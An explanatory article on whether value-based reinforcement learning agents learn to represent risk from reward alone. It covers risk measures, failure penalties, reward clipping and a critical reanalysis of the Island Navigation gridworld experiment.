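# Whether value-based reinforcement learning agents learn to represent risk from reward alone

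## What counts as representing risk?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A value-based agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers often also want the agent to avoid certain states. For example, a robot should not roll into a pond. Designers usually give the agent a negative reward, called a failure penalty, for entering such a state. It is unclear whether an agent learns from reward alone to distinguish states near the pond from states far from it. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does not, because an agent they trained gave uniformly low values to all states. How widely that conclusion applies depends on what one means by risk and which part of the agent one inspects.

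### How a value-based agent learns

At each step the agent receives a description of its current state, takes an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this four-part record a transition. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

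Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, and the return is the discounted sum from a given moment on:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of −10 on the fifth action from now lowers the current return by 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy π.

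Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after every transition from $s$ to $s'$ it moves one entry part of the way towards a target. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) gives the rule as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

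where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Suppose an entry stands at 2, α is 0.1, and the action ends in the pond at a penalty of −10. The episode is over, so no next state contributes and the target is simply −10. The entry drops to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8. For every other transition the target contains the agent's own estimate for the next state. This is target bootstrapping, and through it a penalty can lower the values of earlier states, one transition at a time.

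A table does not work when the state is an image. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaces it with a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in the last four frames of a video game and outputs one Q-value for each available action. Training reduces the squared difference between the output and the target. All states share the network's weights, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, which cannot happen in a table.

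To keep learning stable, DQN agents store transitions in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in the Atari experiments. They train on random samples from the buffer, which breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps. Later versions also compute the targets with a separate target network, a copy of the main network that is updated only periodically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) describes the target network as a guard against unstable or collapsed learning. Agents usually explore with the ε-greedy rule, acting at random with probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest Q-value.

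Whether a state is risky depends on the policy, and Q-learning estimates the return of the greedy policy while the agent follows one that explores. A cell on the bank of the pond is safe under a policy that always walks inland. But if the agent explores with ε = 0.1 and one of the four equally likely random moves leads into the water, it has a 2.5% chance of falling in each time it moves from that cell.

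### Probability, distance and spread

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a state as the probability that the agent, starting there and following policy π, ends in an error state:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = P(\text{some later state is an error state} \mid s_0 = s)$$

Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to measure an explosion, which might kill people, on the same scale. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses this definition. The definition doesn't account for how soon a failure happens or how bad it is, though severity hardly matters in a gridworld where all failures are alike.

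Other definitions of risk count the steps to failure. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) defines a danger state as one from which a catastrophe is reachable within a small number of transitions, whether or not the current policy would go that way. Mani and colleagues label each visited state with the number of actions the agent took before it failed, and train a model to predict the distribution of that number. Their measure therefore depends on the behaviour that produced the data. It also includes the probability of failure within the horizon, since one outcome in the distribution is that no failure occurs in that time.

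A third tradition, with roots in finance, looks at the return itself: how widely it varies, or how bad its worst outcomes are. The common measure of the lower tail is conditional value at risk, CVaR, the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes. If VaR$_x$ is the return that a fraction $x$ of outcomes fall at or below, then *Return Capping* (2025) defines

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_x(Z)\,dx$$

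for a random return $Z$ (α is now the fraction, not the learning rate). At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean. A designer can apply CVaR once to the whole return or afresh at every step, and the choice has consequences: *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) notes that the step-by-step objective guarantees an optimal policy that depends on the current state alone, while the single application does not.

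Which of two states is riskier can depend on which of these quantities is used. For example, suppose a gridworld gives a reward of +10 at the goal, −10 in the water and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. State A lies between the goal and the water. From there, the policy steps to the goal, but 5% of the time the agent slips and falls into the water. State B is five steps from the water, and the policy takes the agent straight into it.

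| Quantity | State A | State B | Riskier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 5% | 100% | B |
| Steps to the water | 1 | 5 | A |
| Standard deviation of the return | 4.4 | 0 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% of outcomes | −10 | −6.6 | A |
| CVaR, worst 50% of outcomes | 8 | −6.6 | B |
| Expected return | 9 | −6.6 | B |

Even when risk is measured by the lower tail of returns, the result differs depending on how much of the tail is averaged. If the agent never slipped at A, A would still be one step from the water, but it would have no chance of failure and no spread in returns. A high value for A would then correctly estimate the return but misrepresent the distance to the water. Geibel and Wysotzki found a similar mismatch in their gridworld, where a policy that reached the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that reached the goal as fast as possible.

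Papers differ in what they count as risk and how they measure it. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a mapping of published work, lists hazard states, death states and variance in the reward as separate types of risk factor. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk as both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm, and measures it by the CVaR of accumulated costs. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) includes one baseline that sets an agent's CVaR level from the variance in the lower tail of its predicted return, and another that sets it from the distance to the nearest obstacle.

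### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The spread at state A comes from chance in the environment, so researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty. More data would make the estimate of the 5% more precise, but the agent would still slip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. An agent that has never visited a corner of the grid cannot predict what happens there, even if the outcome is always the same.

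*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for agents that predict quantiles of the return. Given many networks that all fit the data seen so far, epistemic uncertainty is the variance of a predicted quantile across the networks, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance over the quantiles after each one has been averaged across the networks. The two add up to the total variance. With only one network they can't be separated, because errors from lack of data also spread the predicted quantiles apart and can be mistaken for chance.

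A high probability of failure is different from both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The agent drowns every time in state B, so once it knows B well, there is almost no uncertainty of either kind. Some experiments use C51, an agent that learns the distribution of the return, to represent aleatoric uncertainty, and Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value estimates on resampled data, to represent epistemic uncertainty. Even if both captured their kind of uncertainty perfectly, they could still fail to identify the states closest to failure.

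### Where in the agent to look

The Q-values are the obvious place to look for a representation of risk, since the agent uses them to choose actions. A distributional agent such as C51, QR-DQN or IQN also learns a return distribution. Every deep network also has hidden features, the activations of its inner layers, from which it computes its outputs.

A Q-value is the mean of a distribution of returns, and very different distributions can have the same mean. In the cliff-walking task of Clements and colleagues, a path along a ledge has an expected return of 4.8, with a 5% chance that the wind blows the agent off when it stands on the ledge. The path away from the ledge always returns 4. Accurate Q-values rank the ledge path higher, but the risk of falling can't be inferred from the value 4.8 alone. An accurate return distribution includes the falls as a separate cluster of low returns.

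A network's hidden features can also contain information about risk that its Q-values do not. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues has 256 units in its last hidden layer, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. With at most 18 actions, the features can vary along at least 238 independent directions without changing any Q-value. Nearness to water could be encoded along one of those directions and have no effect on the output. Because the Q-values are computed only from the features, two states with different Q-values must also have different features. Failing to find risk in the Q-values therefore does not rule it out in the features, but if the features were identical for risky and safe states, the Q-values would be identical too.

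Some designers put information about risk outside the value network. Lipton and colleagues train a separate classifier, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will occur within a set number of steps, using the states that preceded past catastrophes as positive examples. The classifier's success is evidence that the agent's experience contains this information, but not that a Q-network trained on rewards would extract it.

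### Separation, accuracy and use

The weakest criterion for representing risk is separation, which means that the quantity ranks risky states apart from safe ones. One can measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen risky state gets a lower value than a randomly chosen safe one, where 50% means no separation. Subtracting 10 from every Q-value doesn't change the ranking, so low values everywhere do not by themselves show that the agent has failed to tell the states apart.

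Researchers usually look for hidden features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained afterwards to read a property off the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such probes to decode planning concepts from the internal state of an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. A probe's raw accuracy can be misleadingly high. If nine cells in ten are safe, a probe that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this by reporting recovery, which gives the always-safe probe a score of zero. Recovery is (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

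A poor probe score may also mean that the network is too limited to hold the information. Allchin checked this by training the same kind of network directly on the correct labels. On a task where the agent had to track whether a count was even or odd, the supervised network was always right, while a weak reward-trained agent with the same architecture earned no more than random play and its probe stayed at chance. The architecture could therefore represent the state, but this agent had not learned to do so from reward. Allchin studied policy-gradient agents, which adjust their behaviour directly and do not act on Q-values, and probed for a hidden state of the task rather than risk. The result comes from a single-author preprint, but the same check can be applied to risk in value-based agents.

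Accuracy is a stricter criterion than separation because it requires the estimates to match the true values. In a small gridworld, one can compute the true failure probability or expected return of every state under a fixed policy. In other environments, one has to estimate them by running the policy many times from the same state. Each estimate should be compared with the quantity it is meant to estimate. A Q-value of 9 at state A is exactly right as an expected return, even though it does not give the state's 5% failure probability.

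Another criterion is whether the agent uses what it has learned about risk when choosing actions. A greedy agent compares Q-values only within a state, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change what it does there. How well Q-values separate states therefore doesn't determine whether they favor the right action. An agent can also learn the distribution of returns without using all of it. QR-DQN learns quantiles of the return but acts on their mean, which ignores their spread. In the cliff task of Clements and colleagues, it took the ledge and fell more often than any other agent, partly because of its random exploratory moves. Versions that penalized aleatoric spread when choosing actions learned the safe path.

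A high probe score on hidden features does not show that the agent uses the information the probe reads. For this reason, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), a probing study of language-model agents, describes its claims as predictive rather than causal. Intervening on the features is a stronger test. Allchin edits the activations along the direction that the probe reads, checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as expected under the task's rules, and compares the result with that of an equal-sized edit in a random direction. For a DQN on an island, this would mean shifting the features of an inland cell towards "next to water" and checking whether the agent turns away from the shore.

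## Can rewards and failure penalties carry the information at all?

If rewards carry no information about risk, a network cannot learn about risk from them. Even if an agent's Q-values were exactly right, someone who saw only those values could work out the risk of each state in just a few special cases, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

### Task return and failure in one number

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty λ when the agent fails, and failure ends the episode. The reward on step $t$ is then the task reward $g_t$, minus λ if the agent fails on that step. Summing the discounted rewards and taking the expectation gives

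$$Q = G - \lambda F, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_t\Big], \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f_t\Big]$$

where $f_t$ is 1 on the step on which the agent fails and 0 on every other step. $G$ here is the expected task return alone, without the penalty. $F$ is the discounted probability of failure, in which a failure on the very next action counts in full and later ones count for less. Both terms depend on the action, the state and the policy that the agent follows afterwards.

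In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) write the value of a state as a return minus a penalty times a discounted risk. Geibel and Wysotzki multiply the ordinary value by a weight ξ and subtract the risk. They show that if the value and the risk use the same discount factor, the best policies are the same as those under a failure penalty of 1/ξ.

A single Q-value cannot identify both $G$ and $F$. With λ = 10, an action with $G$ = 0.5 and $F$ = 0 has a Q-value of 0.5. An action with $G$ = 0.9 and $F$ = 0.04 has a Q-value of 0.9 − 0.4, which is also 0.5. An agent with perfect Q-values would be indifferent between them, even though only the second ever leads to failure.

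A heavier penalty reduces this ambiguity when the task return is bounded. If the return can only lie between 0 and 1, a Q-value of 0.5 means that $F$ is at most 0.05 at λ = 10, compared with at most 0.5 at λ = 1. Geibel and Wysotzki object that large negative rewards leave the size of the risk unknown. The narrower range weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the difference between 0 and 4% matters a great deal in a chemical plant.

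Evaluating the same policy at a second penalty would settle the question. At λ = 20, the first action keeps its Q-value of 0.5 and the second drops to 0.1, because each unit increase in λ lowers an action's Q-value by its $F$. An agent that trains at a single penalty never gets this second equation. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid the problem by estimating return and risk separately for each state and action, and combining the two estimates only to choose an action.

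Setting λ to zero doesn't remove all information about failure from the return either. An agent that drowns loses whatever reward it would have earned later, so failure still lowers $G$. In Geibel and Wysotzki's 6 × 6 gridworld, the agent earned 1 at a goal and nothing for entering an error state, and 21% of its moves went in a wrong direction. The policy with the highest return still mostly kept away from the error states. Compared with the policy that minimized risk, it put only two more cells above the 13% risk limit and raised the average value from 0.442 to 0.46. The lost future reward had most of the effect of a penalty here, but it would have little effect in a task where the agent had nothing left to earn.

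### When the value is the probability of failure

One reward scheme removes the ambiguity completely. The agent receives −1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Then $G$ is zero, λ is 1, and $F$ is the probability of failure, so the value of a state is minus the probability that the agent fails from there. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this by noting that the failure signals in any episode add up to 1 or 0, and the mean of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1.

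Ordinary value updates can compute a cell's chance of failure. If the policy is equally likely to lead from a cell to one with a 20% chance of failure or one with a 40% chance, the original cell's chance is 30%. Bootstrapped targets average the next cells' values in the same way, but the values are negative because failure is penalized.

Discounting brings back some of the ambiguity. At γ = 0.9, a guaranteed failure on the fifth action and a 66% chance of failure on the next action both have a value of about −0.66. The value still measures danger, but it combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come.

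The values also depend on which policy they evaluate. Q-learning estimates the return of the best policy, which under failure-only rewards is the one least likely to fail. Each state's value is therefore minus the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there. A state from which some policy never fails has a value of 0, even if the agent's current behaviour would lead to failure within two steps.

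Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They computed the values by brute force on a grid of 401 × 301 states, with a penalty for failure as the only reward. The values were negative in every state from which failure was unavoidable and zero in the rest. Only a threshold between −0.0054 and 0 would separate the two sets of states. They used a discount factor of 0.6, which shrinks a penalty of 1 to about 0.006 when it is ten steps away. A network with estimation errors of that size would blur the boundary between the sets. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks learn such values from failure-only rewards.

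### A cell beside the water

Most tasks also reward the agent for reaching a goal, and the focus on the best continuation then has a surprising effect. For example, suppose a deterministic gridworld gives a reward of 1 at the goal, −1 in the water and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The agent stands two steps from the goal, with a wall on one side and either water or more land on the other. Each entry in the table assumes that the agent acts optimally after its first move.

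| First move | Cell beside water | Inland cell |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Into the wall, staying in place | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One step back | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Towards the open side | −1 | 0.729 |
| Best action | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the four actions | 0.36 | 0.79 |

The best action is worth 0.9 in both cells because the agent can walk straight to the goal from either, and the water next to one of them doesn't lower that value. A plot of each cell's highest Q-value would therefore show no difference, and a researcher might conclude that the agent had learned nothing about the water. A plot of the mean Q-value over actions would show a clear difference, because the mean includes the one action that enters the water.

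A larger penalty does not change the best-action value. At a penalty of 1,000, the mean action value beside the water falls to about −249, but the best action is still worth 0.9. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this for deterministic worlds. Their proof uses the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. Once the penalty is large enough to keep optimal policies inside the kernel, the values of the states in it no longer depend on the penalty.

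Outside the kernel, the values keep falling as the penalty grows. With a large enough penalty, every state in the kernel has a higher value than every state outside it, so the values perfectly separate doomed states from the rest. That can be useful for a satellite or a car, which may already be moving too fast to stop. In a simple gridworld, however, the agent can always turn round on the last dry cell, so no dry cell is doomed. The penalty then does not affect the best-action value of any cell where the agent can stand.

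The greedy values of the two cells differ when moves can slip. Suppose the move towards the goal slips to the open side once in ten tries, and every other move in the world is reliable. Beside the water, that move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71. Inland it is worth about 0.88, because a slip only adds a short detour. It is still the best action in both cells, so these are the greedy values. An experiment on whether a Q-network represents nearby danger must therefore include random slips or examine the values of individual actions.

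### Cliff walking

The agent's own exploration is another source of slips, but Q-learning leaves it out of the target. The algorithm SARSA leaves it in. Its name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Where Q-learning takes the highest Q-value in the next state, SARSA takes the Q-value of the action that the agent actually chooses there:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

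If that action is sometimes a random step into the water, arriving beside the water is worth less. With the Q-values in the table, an agent that moves at random one time in ten averages about 0.85 beside the water and 0.89 inland. Continued exploration on later steps would lower both figures somewhat.

The cliff-walking task in the standard reinforcement learning textbook shows how this affects behaviour. Unlike on the windy ledge of Clements and colleagues, each action has a predictable result. The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The start and the goal are in the two bottom corners, and the cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Q-learning learns the shortest route, which takes 13 steps along the edge. Because the agent still explores while it trains, it occasionally falls. SARSA learns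 a longer route further up the grid and collects more reward during training.

At ε = 0.1, each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over ten steps, the chance is about 22%, for an expected penalty of more than 20. Walking one row higher adds only two steps, so SARSA takes the detour. If exploration gradually fades to nothing, the detour is no longer worthwhile and SARSA also settles on the edge.

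SARSA's lower values near the edge are thus accurate estimates of a different quantity, the return of an agent that sometimes takes random exploratory steps. If risk is defined by the behaviour the agent actually follows, these values are more informative than Q-learning's. They still do not measure distance to the cliff, and an agent that explored less would have a higher value in the same cell.

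### How large the penalty has to be

The failure penalty λ also has to be large enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent chooses between two routes, without discounting. The risky route earns 1 if it succeeds but fails with probability 0.1, so $G$ = 0.9 and $F$ = 0.1. The safe route always earns 0.8. The Q-values are 0.9 − 0.1λ for the risky route and 0.8 for the safe one, so the agent takes the risky route when λ < 1 and the safe route when λ > 1. At λ = 1 the Q-values are equal, even though only the risky route can fail.

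Rarer failures require larger penalties to make the safe route the better choice. If the risky route fails only 1% of the time, its expected value is 0.99 − 0.01λ, and the safe route is better only when λ exceeds 19.

Massiani and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world some finite penalty is always sufficient, as is any larger one. They assume that once an agent can no longer avoid failure, it fails within $T$ steps. Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so their bound contains the factor $1/\gamma^T$, which at γ = 0.9 is 2.9 for $T$ = 10 and 194 for $T$ = 50. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf has a badly designed reward of −1 per unit of time on most of the shelf and +1 per unit of time while it falls. With a time horizon of one unit, the smallest sufficient penalty under their formula is 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and 295 if it lasts five.

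The task reward matters just as much. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded the satellite only for resting at its target point, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the target height at any speed, it could collect reward on its way to certain failure, so the penalty had to reach 111.

These results do not extend to designers who accept some risk. If a designer will tolerate failure one time in ten, a low penalty makes the agent always fail and a high one makes it never fail. Massiani and colleagues point out that at the single penalty in between, the safe and unsafe actions have equal values, so every mixture of them is optimal, including those that exceed the designer's limit. They expect their guarantees to hold under random disturbances only if the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur.

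For worlds where chance makes some failures unavoidable, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask for the least that a sensible penalty should achieve, which is an optimal policy that fails as rarely as possible. They consider undiscounted tasks in which failure ends the episode. When task rewards range from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$, their formula usually comes to

$$\lambda = (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

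The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability $C$ is based on each policy's chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a state where these chances differ most, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The required penalty is large when the agent has a lot of time to collect reward or little influence over whether it fails.

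The paper proves that any penalty above this level is sufficient. In the two-route example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the episode lasts one step and $C$ is 0.1, so the formula gives 10. A penalty of 10 is sufficient, but it is ten times the penalty at which the agent switches to the safe route. The paper also claims that every smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. The same example contradicts this, because at λ = 2 the risky route is worth 0.7 and the agent already prefers the safe one.

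The definition of $C$ also has a problem. Read literally, it makes $C$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, as in any gridworld with two dry routes to the goal, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues nevertheless take $C$ to be 1 in deterministic tasks. In practice, their agent uses the gap between the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far as the penalty, without computing $D$ or $C$. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule and reports safe policies in continuous control tasks.

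Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small gridworld with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty that the agent estimated itself balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well. The experiments measured failures, returns and training time, so they show that the agents avoided lava but not how their values ranked the cells.

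The proofs have the same limitation, because they concern which policy is best. A penalty can be large enough to produce a safe policy while two cells with different surroundings keep the same best-action value. The proofs also assume exact values. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, because changing the values outside the viability kernel can then change those inside it. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

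### Clipped rewards

Even a well-chosen penalty may be altered before it reaches the learning algorithm. Atari scores differ greatly in scale from game to game, so Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Other implementations clip rewards to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, which leaves rewards within the range unchanged and sets those outside it to the nearest limit.

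Either method turns a failure penalty of 1,000 into a penalty of 1. Suppose the risky route from the earlier example fails 5% of the time, so that it is worth 0.95 − 0.05λ. The safe route is worth 0.8, so the agent should switch to it once λ exceeds 3. After clipping, λ can't exceed 1, so the risky route is always worth at least 0.9 and the agent prefers it however large a penalty the designer sets.

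*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which limiting losses reverses a choice. An AI assistant can give a moderate answer, which pleases the user 90% of the time (+10) and otherwise dissatisfies them (−20). It can also give a very detailed answer, which pleases the user 95% of the time (+10) and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied (−100). The expected rewards are 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is better. But the user has only 10 units of goodwill left and ends the conversation when they run out, so the assistant can lose at most 10. With both losses limited to −10, the expected rewards become 8 and 9, and the detailed answer is better. Clipping rewards at a minimum of −10 would have the same effect.

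Clipping removes information about the size of a loss. If failure is the only event with a negative reward, the agent still receives a distinct signal for it, and if failure is the only event with any reward, clipping only changes the scale of the values. The clipping method of Mnih and colleagues can distort the rewards more when every step also has a small penalty, because it turns a step penalty of 0.1 into 1, the same as the penalty for drowning. C51 also limits the range of returns it can represent.

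### No data about failure

An agent may also never receive the penalty, either because its designers consider failure too dangerous to allow even in training or because they train it only on records of safe behaviour. Its data then lack the information that the reward function contains.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, studied such a case in FrozenLake, a 16-cell gridworld where the agent crosses ice with holes in it. A fixed policy that avoided the holes collected the data. Training never updated the Q-values of unsafe actions, so they stayed at their initial value of zero. Near the holes, ordinary Q-learning produced fairly uniform values that were too high. The evidence for this pattern is a visual comparison of Q-value maps, without a separation score.

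In the water example, if the agent never tries the step into the water, that action keeps its initial value of 0 instead of falling to −1. This raises the mean beside the water from 0.36 to 0.61 and removes most of the difference from the inland cell. If the table had started at 1, the step into the water would look like the best action, and an agent forbidden to try it could never correct the mistake. In a neural network, the value of an untried action depends on how the network generalizes from the actions in its training data, so it can be high or low.

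Lim and colleagues remedy this by changing the target, replacing the highest Q-value in the next state with a soft average that gives little weight to actions the data-collecting policy rarely takes. The resulting values rose smoothly along safe paths and were lower near the holes. The agent separated the cells better even though the rewards were the same as before, so the additional information came from the choices of a policy that someone had already made safe.

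A safety filter removes the same data in another way. It is a program that replaces any action that would lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent behind a perfect filter never enters such a state during training and can still learn the best safe policy. They observed no violations during training in their simulated robot tasks. The guarantee holds for the finished agent only if it keeps the same filter, because the agent learns the value of each action after the filter has corrected it. If the filter replaces every step into the water with a step towards the goal, both actions have a Q-value of 0.9 in the cell beside the water. Without the filter, a greedy agent could break that tie by stepping into the water.

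## What did the Island Navigation experiment find?

The claim that agents do not learn to represent risk from reward alone comes from an experiment in a small gridworld called Island Navigation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as one of a set of simple tests for safety problems. Mani and colleagues later changed it and used it to motivate a method that gives agents explicit information about nearby danger.

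### The original island

A robot starts on one cell of an island and has to reach a goal cell by moving left, right, up or down. It isn't waterproof, so entering a water cell breaks it and ends the episode. Reaching the goal adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent also receives its Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell, which is the number of horizontal and vertical moves it would need to get there. A cell on the shore has a distance of 1.

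Leike and colleagues supplied this distance because they were studying safe exploration. They wanted the agent to keep the distance above zero even while learning. An agent that learns about water only from penalties can't do this, because it has to fall in at least once to find out that water is bad.

The experiment tested two agents on the island, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy directly, while Rainbow adds several improvements to DQN, including a distributional output like that of C51. Neither had a mechanism for obeying the distance constraint, so both ignored it. Both still learned to solve the island, after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

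A value-based agent can therefore learn from reward to cross this island without drowning. But the island never changed, so the agent could succeed by memorizing one short sequence of moves. Leike and colleagues also tuned the agents considerably across their gridworlds and discarded the worst quarter of 20 training runs, which would hide an occasional run that got stuck. They measured returns and falls into the water, but did not examine how Rainbow's values differed between the shore and the interior.

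### Four islands

Mani and colleagues made four versions of the island, with different start cells, goal cells and water, and picked one at random for each episode to prevent memorization. The network received an image of the whole grid. Every move had a predictable result, as in the original.

| | Original island | Four-island version |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | One | Four, one drawn at random per episode |
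| Input | A number for each cell | Image of the whole grid |
| Reward at the goal | +50 | Positive, size not stated |
| Reward per ordinary step | −1 | Apparently 0 |
| Entering water | Robot breaks, episode ends | Heavy penalty of unstated size, episode ends |
| Step limit | 100 | 100 |
| Distance to water | Supplied, but both agents ignored it | Added to the input for comparison |
| Value-based agents | Rainbow | DQN, C51, Bootstrapped DQN |

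The step reward in the second column is inferred from Mani and colleagues' statement that the agent is rewarded only at the goal, which suggests they removed the original penalty of 1 per step.

The main comparison was between a DQN that saw only the image and one that also received the distance to water, which the researchers call a reasonable proxy for safety. A risky state in this experiment is therefore one that is few steps from failure, regardless of how likely the agent's policy is to lead there.

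### Results with and without the distance

The DQN without the distance learned low Q-values for all states. It explored the island at first but soon settled into moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start, which is the closest it can get to standing still because it has no action for staying in place. It stayed out of the water, but it used up the 100 steps without finishing the task and earned a low average return.

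The DQN with the distance gave low Q-values to cells at distance 1 and high Q-values to cells at distance 3. It explored more of the island and converged to an optimal policy. Mani and colleagues conclude that the first agent overestimated the risk of every state because of penalties it received early in training, an effect known as primacy bias.

Some details of the failure are unclear. Mani and colleagues write in the main text that the agent without the distance does not "consistently" reach the goal, but in the figure caption they write that it fails to reach it. The first wording could describe an agent that solves one of the four islands and gets stuck on the others. They don't break down the results by layout, and they show Q-values for only one. They don't state how many times they repeated the gridworld training, though they report averages over five runs for their simulated robot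 tasks.

Mani and colleagues trained the other two agents, C51 and Bootstrapped DQN, on the same islands, but report neither agent's performance in the text or the figure's caption. The code libraries they cite are general collections of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Without a stated result, the experiment can't support a conclusion about either agent.

Even a perfect C51 might have gained little from learning the distribution of returns in this environment. The moves are reliable and the image shows which island the agent is on, so under a fixed policy each action leads to exactly one return, and the correct distribution has no spread on the shore or inland. Bootstrapped DQN had a better chance of behaving differently, because its value estimates can differ for parts of the island that the agent has rarely visited, which can encourage the agent to explore them.

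### Are the low values wrong?

Low values can be correct for an agent that never reaches the goal. For example, the rewards might be +10 at the goal, −10 in the water and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. From a cell five moves from the goal, the best policy then has a return of 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6. But if the agent moves back and forth between dry cells forever, wherever it starts, its return is 0, and 0 is the correct value of every dry cell under its policy.

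A penalty per step would lower the correct values further. At −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a full episode of pacing has a return of about −63, even if the agent never goes near the water. Low values alone therefore don't show that an agent overestimates its risk of drowning, because they may accurately reflect its failure to reach the goal.

However, the correct values for pacing differ between actions. In the example without a step cost, a move to another dry cell has a Q-value of 0 and a move into the water has a Q-value of −10. A shore cell with water on one side averages −2.5 over its four actions, while an inland cell averages 0. An agent that evaluated its own pacing perfectly would still separate the two cells by this measure.

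Q-learning also aims to estimate the best policy's values, so a value of 0 is wrong in a cell from which the agent could earn 6.6. But this error concerns the goal, because the agent may know exactly which moves lead into the water and not have learned that a dry route leads to a reward. A value of −5 for a move between two inland cells would be a different error, since the agent never drowns under either policy. Only this second error fits the explanation that the agent overestimates risk.

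Telling the two errors apart requires the numerical Q-values, with the moves into water separated from the rest. Mani and colleagues plot the distribution of Q-values over all state-action pairs, but they describe it only as uniformly low and do not compare it with the true returns of either policy. If even the moves into water had the same values as the moves inland, the agent would have failed to represent the most immediate danger on the island. "Uniformly low" is consistent with this failure but too imprecise to establish it.

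The same caution applies to the successful agent. As the earlier example showed, water beside a cell does not lower the value of the best action there when moves are reliable. A shore cell next to the goal should have a very high best-action value. Low Q-values at distance 1 are correct for actions that enter the water, but they would be too low for a safe step from the shore towards a nearby goal. The agent's optimal policy shows only that it ranked the actions correctly along its routes, not that its values were accurate. The contrast between shore and inland cells may partly reflect a rough rule the agent learned, that nearby water means a low return.

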